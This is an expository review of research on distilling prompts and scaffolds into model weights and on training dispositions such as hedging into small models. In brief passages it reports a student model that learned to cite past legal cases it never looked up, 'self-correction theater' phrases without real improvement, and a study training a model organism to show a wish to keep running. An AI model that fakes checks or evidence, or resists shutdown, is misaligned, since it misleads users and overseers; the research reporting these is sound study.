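Ordinary context distillation requires a new training run for every prompt. To avoid this, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network that generates a LoRA adapter from a text in a single pass. The adapter is meant to make the model respond as it would with the text in its context. The network has 309 million parameters, and in tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model it produced an adapter in less than a second.

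The savings are largest for long texts. Answering a question about a 128,000-token document took more than 12 GB of extra memory with the document in the context and less than 50 MB with an adapter. On a standard reading test, the adapted model's score was 82.5% of the score the model got with the passage in its context.

Charakorn and colleagues suggest that developers could internalise safety instructions in the same way, but these tests measure how well the model recalls facts. A generated adapter might enable the model to repeat the instruction "Tell the user when you are unsure" without changing how it answers. The method would also save little for a product with one fixed prompt, because the developer can distil that prompt once on a server and ship the result. It would be more useful on a phone whose user writes and changes their own instructions, though the phone would have to store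 and run the second network or send the instructions to a server.

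## Moving a scaffold into the weights

A student model trained to imitate a scaffold lacks the code that stored intermediate results and determined what to ask next, so it may be unable to represent what the scaffold does. Two papers from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on whether a model can absorb a scaffold. In one, students performed well below the scaffolds they learned from, while in the other, a student slightly outperformed the scaffold it replaced.

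### Small students trained on search records

The main experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) used transformers with about 680,000 parameters, small enough to train from scratch many times. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The other was to solve Sokoban puzzles on a five-by-five grid, in which the player pushes a box onto a target.

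Both scaffolds carry out a search. In the one called VGB, the model proposes a step and the code estimates whether that step has made success less likely. Let V(s) be the model's chance of finishing correctly from position s, and V(s, a) its chance after step a. The code takes the step back with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s, a) / V(s))

where ε is a small minimum. If a step cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15%, the code undoes it 75% of the time. The other scaffold, A* search, keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising one first, considering only the two moves that the model rates most likely.

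The students had the same size and architecture as the model inside the scaffold. They learned by SFT on complete records of the search, including the steps the code undid, and then had to write such records without the scaffold. Students that began as copies of the base model reached accuracy close to the base model's and well below the scaffolded teacher's. Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model.

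A student can fall short because it had too little training, the training method was unsuitable, or no setting of its weights would reproduce the teacher. To test the first explanation, Gai and colleagues varied the number of records, the length of training, the format of the records and the mix of puzzles. Using 20 times as many records barely changed the student's accuracy, and no combination reached the teacher's. They then varied the student's size. On Sokoban, the smallest student trailed the A* scaffold by 65 percentage points, and the best of the larger ones trailed it by 13. The largest students trained on VGB records outperformed their teacher.

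This pattern is consistent with a capacity limit but does not prove one. Larger networks are often easier to train, and a network may fail to learn a behaviour that some setting of its weights would produce. The researchers used only SFT on the teacher's text and did not try on-policy distillation. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends partly on the assumption that capacity is the main limit.

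Gai and colleagues also report that a same-size student can absorb a simpler scaffold, but the evidence for this is weaker. The code deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier finds a mistake, and the student learns to request the deletion itself. The student in this table learned from records that included some strings with unfamiliar bracket frequencies:

| | Familiar bracket frequencies | Reversed frequencies |
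|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Student | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Scaffold with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |

On familiar strings, where there was little room to improve on the base model, the student made about half of the possible improvement. On the others, it made about an eighth.

### A search made of simple lookups

Gai and colleagues wanted to show that some gaps have nothing to do with training, so they proved a theorem about a simpler problem. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links, contains a route from one given point to another. For example, if the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→B, D→F and E→F, can F be reached from A?

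In the scaffold, the model only answers questions such as "Is there a link from B to D?", which it can look up in its input. The code does the rest. In each round, it asks about links from the points it has just reached to those it has not reached yet:

| Round | Searching from | Lookups | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | 2 | F |
| 4 | F | 1 | none |

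The search ends after 14 lookups, and F is among the points reached. In a graph with N points, the code never makes more than N² lookups, because it checks each ordered pair at most once. If we delete the link D→F, the answer changes to no, although E→F still leads into F. No single lookup shows whether F can be reached, because that depends on how the links combine.

Without the scaffold, the student has to work out the answer from the whole graph in a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can solve only problems in TC0, the class that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Finding a route is in NL, the class of problems that a machine with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly. To find a route, the machine can guess one link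 at a time and store little more than its current point.

Finding a route is also one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into a question about routes. If a fixed-depth network could answer all such questions, every problem in NL would be in TC0. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NL are not in TC0, but no one has proved it, so the theorem has to assume it.

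A short chain of thought does not change the result. Recording the links among 32 points takes 1,024 bits. If the student may first write ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, it can write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel with two extra layers. The same argument works whenever the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. With 100 tokens there would be about 10³⁰ chains, far too many to check this way.

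### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem still allows for longer reasoning, in which a student could write out every round of the table above, using more tokens for larger graphs. Gai and colleagues illustrated the value of this with 20-step arithmetic problems. A three-layer model that had learned to write only the early steps did much worse alone than in a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for each step and checked them against the correct solution. Once it had learned to write 19 or 20 steps, it matched the scaffold on its own. The model learned those steps from correct solutions rather than from the scaffold's records, so the experiment shows what a model can represent but doesn't test whether distillation can teach it.

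The theorem also does not cover simpler scaffolds. Code that always requests one draft, one brief check and one revision makes a fixed number of calls, and the theorem does not rule out a student learning to do the same. This matters for dispositions because a habit of checking an answer once is closer to such a routine than to an open-ended search.

The theorem also applies to larger students of fixed depth, but it shows only that no such network can handle every graph, however large. A particular network might still handle every graph its users give it. The theorem therefore does not explain why students with more parameters caught up in the experiments. It does not directly explain the failures of the small students either, because they wrote out the whole search instead of a short chain of thought. The theorem proves that some students cannot carry out some scaffolds, but the cause of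 the measured gaps is still an inference.

### The gap in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues found a similar gap with Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. Their scaffold, Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. The calls at the bottom attempt the problem independently, and each call above them writes a new solution after reading several from the level below. With four branches per call and three levels above the bottom, this takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

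The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the 85-call scaffold. The researchers joined the text of each successful run into a single transcript and trained the same model to write it in one response. The trained versions levelled off near 36%, retaining about two-fifths of the scaffold's gain, and their accuracy collapsed when they learned from three-level trees.

Training more of the weights by raising the rank of the LoRA adapter added only 2.2 points, whereas a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. That comparison appears to have used a tree of only four calls, which is easier to imitate. A 4-billion-parameter model is also likely to be better at mathematics already, so its success can't be attributed to its capacity to represent a scaffold alone. The bracket and Sokoban experiments are better tests of that capacity because their students were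 trained from scratch and had no prior knowledge.

Transcripts can also become too long to learn from. With QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in proofs, trees of five to seven calls gave no clear improvement. A 40-call tree did help, but its transcript would have been about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window.

Even a successful student of this kind might need too much memory for a phone. A scaffold can clear the key-value cache between calls, but a student that writes everything in one response has to keep the whole cache. The median transcript of QED-Nano's five-call tree had 208,000 tokens. At the rate calculated earlier for Qwen3-0.6B, a cache of that length would take about 24 GB.

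### Corrections the student could have written

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B, edited spreadsheets, operated simulated apps and worked out which chemicals could be combined to make a given molecule. Its only tool ran commands in a Linux sandbox.

For each field, another model, Kimi K3, studied the student's failures and built a scaffold of tools, written skills, notes and code that blocked common mistakes. The researchers then turned the scaffold into private guidance for a reviewing model. As the student worked on training tasks, the reviewer read each response before it took effect and either approved or replaced it. The reviewer could not see hidden answers or inspect the student's files, and every replacement had to be something the student could do with its own tool.

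For example, some spreadsheets contain a few completed cells that show what the user wants. The original scaffold compares the files itself and, if the student has overwritten those cells, stops it from finishing. The reviewer instead replaces the student's attempt to finish with a command that compares them. The command and its result enter the record, and the student learns to run the check itself.

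The reviewer for the training data was GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the student. It wrote 13% of the tokens in the app records, about half in the spreadsheet records and 94% in the chemistry records. *Harness-Zero* also describes experiments in which one model played both student and reviewer, but those involved no training.

Ye and colleagues used SFT to train a separate student for each field and tested it without the specialised scaffold or the reviewer:

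| | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained student with scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained student without scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

The 21-point gain from training is far outside the sampling error, but the 2.6-point lead over the scaffold is well within it because each field had only 56 to 100 test items. A single student trained on all three fields averaged 35.8%, below the scaffold. Removing the specialised scaffold reduced input tokens per task by 27% to 87%.

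The researchers also tested the trained student for 28 behaviours that the scaffold had brought out, such as reloading a saved workbook to check it. For each behaviour, they chose tasks on which the untrained student had shown it with the scaffold but not without it. The trained student showed the behaviour on 82.3% of these tasks, averaged over the 28 behaviours. It reloaded the workbook in all 17 relevant cases, but read every page of a list of results in only 21 of 53.

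This is direct evidence that the student's habits changed, although the way the tasks were chosen somewhat exaggerates the change, because the untrained student would probably have shown some of the behaviours by chance in a second run without the scaffold. The tests also did not measure whether the trained student ran unnecessary checks.

### What the student learned from

Ye and colleagues compared several sources of training data, testing every student without the specialised scaffold:

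| Training data | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% |
| Student's own successful attempts | 31.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts | 20.0% | 32.1% | 12.0% |
| Student's attempts, reviewed without guidance | 28.0% | 48.2% | 11.0% |
| Student's attempts, reviewed with guidance | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% |

In the app tasks, the student trained to copy attempts by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often got stuck. It repeated the same command at least five times in 20.8% of its test attempts, compared with 1.2% for the student trained on guided corrections. This is probably because the stronger model's records contain few examples of recovering from the student's mistakes, a common weakness of off-policy training.

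In the app tasks, however, most of the improvement did not depend on the scaffold. Training on the student's own successes raised its score by 23 points, and guided review added another 9. Guidance made a much clearer difference in the other two fields.

Two further chemistry tests show why the form of the records matters. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62% of the training tasks with the specialised scaffold attached, but a student trained on those records scored only 3% and kept trying to call tools that were no longer there. In the second, the reviewer could see the correct answers, and 98.6% of the records ended in success, but the student scored only 15%. When the reviewer gave guidance without seeing the answers, only 59.4% of the records ended in success, but the student scored 30%. Corrections based on a known answer may not help on the next problem the way a procedure does.

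### Whether the results conflict

The findings of Gai and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues are compatible, because their students faced different limits. The Harness-Zero student still acted over many turns and could run programs. It could write a short program to find a route through the graph above instead of doing the search itself, so the theorem does not apply to it. Most of the procedures it learned on spreadsheets and apps were also routine, such as inspecting a file before editing it. In chemistry, where the scaffold also supplied a library of reactions and code to generate candidates, the student scored eight points below the scaffold, although that difference could be due to chance.

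The students also had different teachers. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold called a copy of the student, so the student learned only from the output of a model its own size and the search code. The Harness-Zero student learned partly from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, so its score does not show that a model can absorb, without such help, everything it does inside a scaffold.

Review by a weak model can lower scores. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed its own work on the chemistry tasks without guidance, its score fell from 16% to 12%. With the guidance, it scored 36%, compared with 48% with the scaffold attached. Ye and colleagues did not train a student on corrections from its own base model, which would be the closest test of whether the stronger reviewer was necessary.

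### Learning from the student's own attempts

*EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from September, comes closer to that test. The student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced all the attempts in the main training data itself. Claude Opus 4.7 designed scaffolds for 23 kinds of task, mostly involving long documents, and the student solved training problems with the best scaffold for each. GLM-5.2 then rewrote the records of successful attempts to remove references to instructions and tools that would not be available later. At test time, every student used the same plain scaffold.

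| Training data | Familiar kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Successes with the plain scaffold | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Successes with specialised scaffolds, not rewritten | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| Successes with specialised scaffolds, rewritten | 46.8% | 28.2% |
| Same method, with Qwen designing and rewriting | 42.0% | 18.9% |

Without rewriting, almost none of the improvement carried over to new benchmarks. One student's stated reason for its first action was a mandatory "step 0" that existed only in the old scaffold. It then called a tool that wasn't available and ran out of turns.

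The researchers chose the scaffolds by their scores on the same examples they later used to test familiar tasks, so the 10.9-point gain on those tasks is probably too high. The 9.2-point gain on new benchmarks does not have this problem. That gain disappeared when Qwen did the design and rewriting, which suggests that stronger models contributed something Qwen could not. The all-Qwen version also had about half as much training data, but this probably does not explain the whole difference, because a student trained on only 1,752 records from the main method still reached 22.0% on the new benchmarks.

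*SkillScaffold*, published in October 2026, uses no stronger teacher. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning and had it write its own advice along the way. The model attempts each task four times without help, then writes four candidate skills, which are short procedures based on what worked and what failed. For each skill, the software calculates d, the amount by which adding the skill to the context raises the average log-probability per token of an earlier attempt. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, the skill's score is

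U = ½ · (average d over successes) − ½ · (average d over failures)

If a skill raises the value for successful attempts by 0.04 and lowers it for failed ones by 0.02, its score is 0.03. The highest-scoring skill goes into the context for four more attempts, but only if its score is above zero. Training uses all eight attempts, and the finished model works without any skills in its context.

The method reached 94.8% on household tasks in a text-based simulator and 45.1% on simulated shopping, compared with 85.6% and 36.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A variant in which the model practised writing down skills but never used them in its attempts scored 90.3% and 41.5%. Using the skills therefore accounts for about half of the improvement on household tasks and somewhat less than half on shopping.

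Zhong and colleagues also tracked training tasks where skills had helped early on. Success on these tasks without skills later rose by 17 to 65 points, depending on the benchmark. Further practice on the same tasks could have produced much of that increase, so the variant whose attempts did not include skills is better evidence of internalisation.

### Copying the form of a check

A model distilled from a simple scaffold can outperform it, even when the scaffold uses a model of the same size. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, distilled Qwen3-8B from a scaffold that called the same model twice. To identify the criminal charge in a legal case, the scaffold retrieved similar cases, prompted the model for a draft answer, and then retrieved more cases for and against that answer. Before training, the model's F1 score (out of 100) was 55.3 alone and 60.2 with the scaffold.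 After training, it was 69.5 alone and 68.4 with the scaffold.

The training scaffold had access to labelled cases, so it is less surprising that the student outperformed the test version of the scaffold. Ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled examples, with no scaffold, scored 62.4, which was also higher than the test version's score.

By late in training, the student had also come to cite specific past cases as evidence. It did so in 39 of 40 sampled responses, although its prompt contained no cases. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as learning the shape of the scaffold's reasoning rather than the stored cases. The judge model recorded whether a response cited a case, but not whether the case was real. The change is worrying because a student that learns to write "in a similar case" without looking one up is imitating a check without the evidence that made it useful.

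### Training a small model to use its scaffold

Information that changes during a task cannot be trained into the weights, so some developers may do better to keep a light scaffold and train the model to use it. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon et al., 2026) tested this approach on models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. The scaffold makes no extra model calls and adds a few lines of text to each turn, such as the agent's location, its available actions and a warning when it repeats a failed action.

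Showing a student the scaffold during training is not enough to teach it to use the information. In one comparison on household tasks, 1.7-billion-parameter students distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher were all given the scaffold at test time. The student trained with the scaffold succeeded 43.5% of the time, and the one trained without it succeeded 43.1% of the time.

Choi and colleagues therefore asked the teacher for its next action with and without the scaffold's text. When the two actions differed, they trained the student to prefer the one chosen with the text, unless that action contradicted the scaffold's records. Success rose to 57.4%, and the student became better at escaping unproductive loops. Their analysis suggests that the student had absorbed this habit into its weights but still relied on the scaffold for facts that change during a task, such as what it was carrying.

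## An attempt to train dispositions into very small models

Choi and colleagues kept a light scaffold and trained small agents to use it. In April 2026, Sadasivan reported a more ambitious attempt to train habits such as checking one's work and admitting doubt into models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters, so that they would need neither a prompt nor a scaffold. He works at Tinman Lab, which builds AI systems that run on users' devices. The attempt failed, although the first results looked like a large success. The models had learned to write like a careful model without becoming more careful. Researchers had seen much the same thing three years earlier in models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

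### What imitation can teach

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, many of them from conversations users had shared online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the imitators did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. One imitator gave a completely wrong answer to a technical question in the same layout as ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

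Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy on similar questions rose sharply towards ChatGPT's. The 2023 result therefore applies to broad imitation from a modest amount of data, and later work is consistent with that limit. *Knowledge distillation*, a textbook chapter, describes how DeepSeek used plain SFT to pass the reasoning of its R1 model to students as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Those students saw R1's full working, so they could copy its method as well as its style.

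*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training problems, argues instead that imitation can teach anything a developer can demonstrate, but not what a developer can only judge. A hedge is easy to demonstrate, but knowing which of one's own answers need a hedge is much harder, because it depends on what the student knows, and a teacher's text contains no information about that.

Style and ability are also harder to separate than the superficial alignment hypothesis implies. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that critics have found many tasks on which performance keeps improving with substantial fine-tuning. Format can also improve a model's answers. *Extracting and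 Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that an opening such as "To find" can lead a model to work step by step and reach the right answer.

Traits can also pass from teacher to student models. The forum post *open distillation of hereditary traits* describes students that picked up a teacher's tendency to express negative emotion, even after researchers removed the examples that mentioned it. So Sadasivan's idea was reasonable, but he needed a test that could distinguish the trait from its wording.

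### Four stages of teachers

Sadasivan named seven dispositions: eager, deliberate, adversarial, curious, self-improving, humble and persistent. "Adversarial" here means attacking one's own work, and "humble" means hedging when there is reason to. Each training example went through four stages:

1. Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth and personality.
2. GLM-5 supplied rigour.
3. MiniMax M2.7 supplied criticism.
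4. GLM-5 combined the results in the required format and added honest statements of uncertainty.

The student learned to imitate the final text through SFT with LoRA, and some students then had a round of DPO. The first data set contained 1,085 examples. When training failed, Sadasivan tried two approaches that leave the weights unchanged, damping parts of the network and adding a detector for wrong answers. He tested five models in all, but only three of them have training results:

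| Model | Training | Damping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | | |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | | Yes | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | | |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | | | Yes |
| Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.3B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training text reflected GLM-5's uncertainty rather than Gemma's, a problem with the recipe that better execution could not have fixed. Suppose GLM-5 can reliably identify béchamel as the base of Mornay sauce and Gemma cannot. The training text then gives a confident answer where Gemma should hedge, so a student that imitates it perfectly learns to sound confident even when its own answers are unreliable. Kim and colleagues found the same fault in student models whose teacher could see the solution.

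### Two gains that disappeared

Sadasivan began with Qwen3-0.6B. After training, its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 14.6% to 29.9%. It also gained 33.9 points on the Meta-Cognitive Awareness Score, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged how well a model handled uncertainty in 500 cases. Sadasivan drafted a paper based on these results, but rechecked them before releasing it.

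The programming test had stopped every response after 512 tokens. Doubling the limit reversed the result:

| Limit | Untrained model | Trained student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% (24 problems) | 29.9% (49 problems) | +15.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% (59 problems) | 28.0% (46 problems) | −8.0 points |

Sadasivan blames long blocks of reasoning that the student wrote before its code. But if those blocks had used up the limit, the student should have gained the most from a higher one, and its score barely changed. The untrained model's score more than doubled, so the short limit had evidently been cutting off its responses. Some of them may also have run past 1,024 tokens, in which case 36.0% is still too low.

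If we treat the two models' results as independent, the false gain was 3.4 standard errors from zero, and the loss that replaced it was 1.6. A problem-by-problem comparison might be more precise, but Sadasivan doesn't report one. The corrected scores are good evidence that training did not help Qwen3-0.6B with programming, and weak evidence that it did harm. The false gain would have passed a conventional significance test, because such tests don't detect bias in the measurement.

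The measured gain in self-awareness came from flaws in the judging. In the first evaluation, the judge's prompt treated the two models differently, and hedges in the style of the training data counted as good judgement even when they were misplaced. When Claude scored both models under identical instructions, the student got 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained model 12.39, practically no difference.

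In a further test, a user told the model that its first answer was wrong. The student had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it recovered in 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the untrained model. Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater". The term fits because the phrases brought no improvement, but he does not give the number of conversations. A three-point drop would reach two standard errors only with about 700 conversations per model.

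### Larger students and lost ability

The evidence of harm is much stronger for Qwen3-1.7B. Its score on a revised coding test fell from 83.5% to 67.7% when Sadasivan trained only the attention layers. These percentages match 137 and 111 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and if that was the test, the fall is 3.4 standard errors. The score was 62.8% after training adapters throughout the network, and 51.2% for a version that masked the model's reasoning blocks. A round of DPO on pairs filtered for format did not fix the problem.

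Sadasivan found the cause in the data. In 89% of the examples, the teachers had written English essays with headings and lists instead of code. When he asked the trained student for a program, it wrote an essay about programming. Because this is a fault in one data set, the result doesn't show whether 1,085 carefully checked programs would have done the same damage.

He then changed the subject to French cooking, where he could check answers against standard references, and the model to Gemma 4 E2B. A judge model, DeepSeek V3.2, wrote a checklist of three to five facts for each question. On 100 held-out questions, Gemma's responses included an average of 45.2% of these facts before SFT and DPO, and 37.9% after. The training text was correct this time. For example, its entry on beurre blanc gave 88°C as the temperature above which the sauce is at risk.

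Gemma may have lost access to facts it had learned, as Sadasivan concludes, but a checklist only counts the facts a response contains. A response that omits a fact gets the same score whether the model lost access to it or wrote about something else instead. The size of the drop is also uncertain. If the scores of individual responses had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for short checklists, a difference of 7.3 points would be about 1.7 standard errors.

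The published results also include no measure of disposition for Gemma or Qwen3-1.7B after training, so they do not show whether the trained Gemma hedged more often when it was wrong, which was the goal of the training. For the training experiments, the claim that dispositions did not change is based only on Qwen3-0.6B.

### Why style might win

Sadasivan attributes the damage to the style the examples shared. Every response had a warm opening, neat headers and a teacher's tone, so each training step pushed the weights towards that style. The facts differed from one response to the next, so no single fact got much reinforcement. This explains well why a student picks up style first, but less well why it would lose facts it already had.

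Another possible cause is that other models wrote the training text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals or a wish to keep running. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each response, then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. Compared with models trained on their own rewrites, those trained on GPT-4.1's showed the trait more strongly but lost more accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

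Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable teacher, also lowered accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered it about as little as the student's own did. The loss seems to depend on how close the text is to something the student might have written. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in the student's own answers to unrelated questions from the start of training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Sadasivan's teachers all came from model families other than the student's, and his recipe did not mix in the student's own answers.

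The models' small size probably made matters worse, though it can't be the whole cause. Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, warns that student models often just copy the kind of response their teacher gave in training, which limits how well they generalise. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) found that fine-tuning all the weights harmed mathematical reasoning in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It recommends small adapters, which Sadasivan was already using, for instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5.

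By contrast, *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' queries from 22.2% to 60.5%. Its calibration also improved, and it kept its general language ability. The model improved only on the kinds of task in its training data, and training could not supply knowledge it lacked. A model this small can therefore learn a new format and better calibration on a narrow task without losing its general abilities.

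### Damping attention heads

Sadasivan next tried scaling down the outputs of some attention heads, without changing the model's weights. The heads in an attention layer work in parallel, and a final matrix combines their outputs. He looked for heads that behaved differently in correct and wrong responses and multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1 before the layer combined them. If a few heads made the model prone to overconfidence and other parts of the network stored the facts, this would reduce the overconfidence and leave the facts intact.

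| Model | Disposition | Effect on disposition | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Admitting doubt | None | 7 points worse |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Checking its work | Wrong direction | None |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Admitting doubt | Inconsistent | Fell, then recovered |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, new random seed | Admitting doubt | Wrong direction | Worse |

Sadasivan repeated the third run because it had looked promising at some settings. He then tried another way of searching for heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B. For each head, he averaged the activations over correct responses and over wrong ones, and measured where each response fell along the line between the two averages. In the top heads, the correct and wrong responses were more than 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is normally a large separation.

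He dismissed this result because the two averages pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96 to 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. That is not a sufficient reason, because two groups of responses can have averages this closely aligned and still be easy to tell apart. For example, the averages (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but the two groups are easy to separate if individual responses vary by only 0.1 in the second entry.

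A better reason for doubt is that he drew the line using the same responses he then measured along it. This creates a separation even in random noise. With k independent dimensions and n responses in each group, it is about

√(2k / n)

standard deviations. For 50 responses per group and 42 dimensions, that gives 1.3. Measuring a new set of responses along the same line would have shown whether there was anything there. Sadasivan ran no damping test on these heads, so the case against this approach consists of four runs on two of the seven dispositions.

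### A detector for wrong answers

The last approach kept the model's answers and tried to add hedges where they belonged. Gemma sounded almost equally certain in its correct and wrong answers about cooking, so it had plenty of room for improvement. Sadasivan calls this a typical result of RLHF, but he did not test a version of Gemma from before preference tuning, so the cause is a guess.

His detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Let h be the activation in the last layer at the final token of a response. The probe estimates the chance that the response is correct as

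σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the vector w and the number b. If the estimate is low, the software puts a hedge in front of the answer. This costs almost nothing to run and cannot damage what the model knows.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. If each correct response is paired with each wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher, and chance is 0.5. Sadasivan used 100 of Gemma's responses, 58 correct and 42 wrong, and cross-validated the probe by repeatedly training it on four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest. The AUC was 0.683.

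He then tested the probe on 193 new prompts. The last column shows how much more often the system would assert its correct answers than its wrong ones:

| | AUC | Gap in assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan's target on new prompts | 0.63 | 15 points |
| Gemma without the probe | | 0.9 points |
| Gemma, cross-validation | 0.683 | 34.1 points |
| Gemma, new prompts | 0.516 | 4.3 points |
| Gemma, new prompts, average of last four layers | 0.557 | 13.0 points |
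| SmolLM2, new prompts | 0.519 | 18.8 points |

The probe for Gemma was close to useless on new prompts. Its AUC on those prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value is unlikely to be above 0.61.

SmolLM2 adds very little to this. It got only nine of the 193 new questions right, so a single correct answer moves its gap by 11 points, and Sadasivan rightly ignores the gap of 18.8. Having so few correct answers also makes the AUC imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could be 0.7, well above the target. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a success, although Sadasivan treats SmolLM2 as a second model on which the method failed.

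### Whether the new prompts were comparable

The new prompts seem to come from a different distribution than the old ones, although Sadasivan describes the distribution as the same. On the new prompts, the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5% for Gemma, a difference of five standard errors, and from 56% to 4.7% for SmolLM2. He also calls the new set "error-correction prompts", so the task may have changed.

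The new questions may not have been harder. Sadasivan also had a judge model rate the factual accuracy of the same responses, and Gemma passed on 49% of the original prompts and 52% of the new ones. Gemma therefore did worse on the new prompts according to the checklists but not according to the judge, possibly because the checklists for the new prompts were stricter. With the judge's ratings, the probe's performance was close to chance even in cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.533.

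Labels of this kind can by themselves determine the result. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to four bits. On short-answer trivia questions, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. On a second set of questions, where a program marked answers by the words they shared with the correct and incorrect options, the AUCs were 0.46 to 0.59. The program marked about 60% of the answers as correct, although models of this size normally get fewer than 30% right. The trivia results are imprecise because each model answered only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions correctly, but the contrast is a good reason to check the marking before concluding that a detector works poorly.

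Sadasivan also trained probes for four dispositions, using the judge's ratings as labels. The probes had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.60 in cross-validation and 0.44 to 0.52 on new prompts. He suggests the values below 0.5 come from probes that had learned irrelevant features such as topic or length, but these values are close enough to 0.5 to be due to chance.

### Whether the final token records only style

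Sadasivan attributes all three failures to one cause. He argues that in models of this size, the activation at the final token encodes that the model has finished a long, confident answer about cooking, but not whether the answer is true. He compared five correct and five wrong responses and found the same openings, structure and tone in both.

This partly agrees with work on larger models. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at different points in a response and found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the AUC for Mistral-7B was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the final token. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.83 and 0.81. The end of a response is often a poor place to probe, but in these models it still carried considerable signal.

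Smaller models also have some signal. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reached AUCs of 0.726 and 0.705 with models of 1.4 and 1.5 billion parameters, reading the activations just before the answer or at its first few tokens. They found no reliable signal below 400 million parameters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report 0.693 for short answers, using a method tested on models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Like Sadasivan, they read the final token, but in a short answer that token is usually part of the answer itself. Their best layers were about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas Sadasivan read only the last four. The paper now has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its figure should be treated with some caution.

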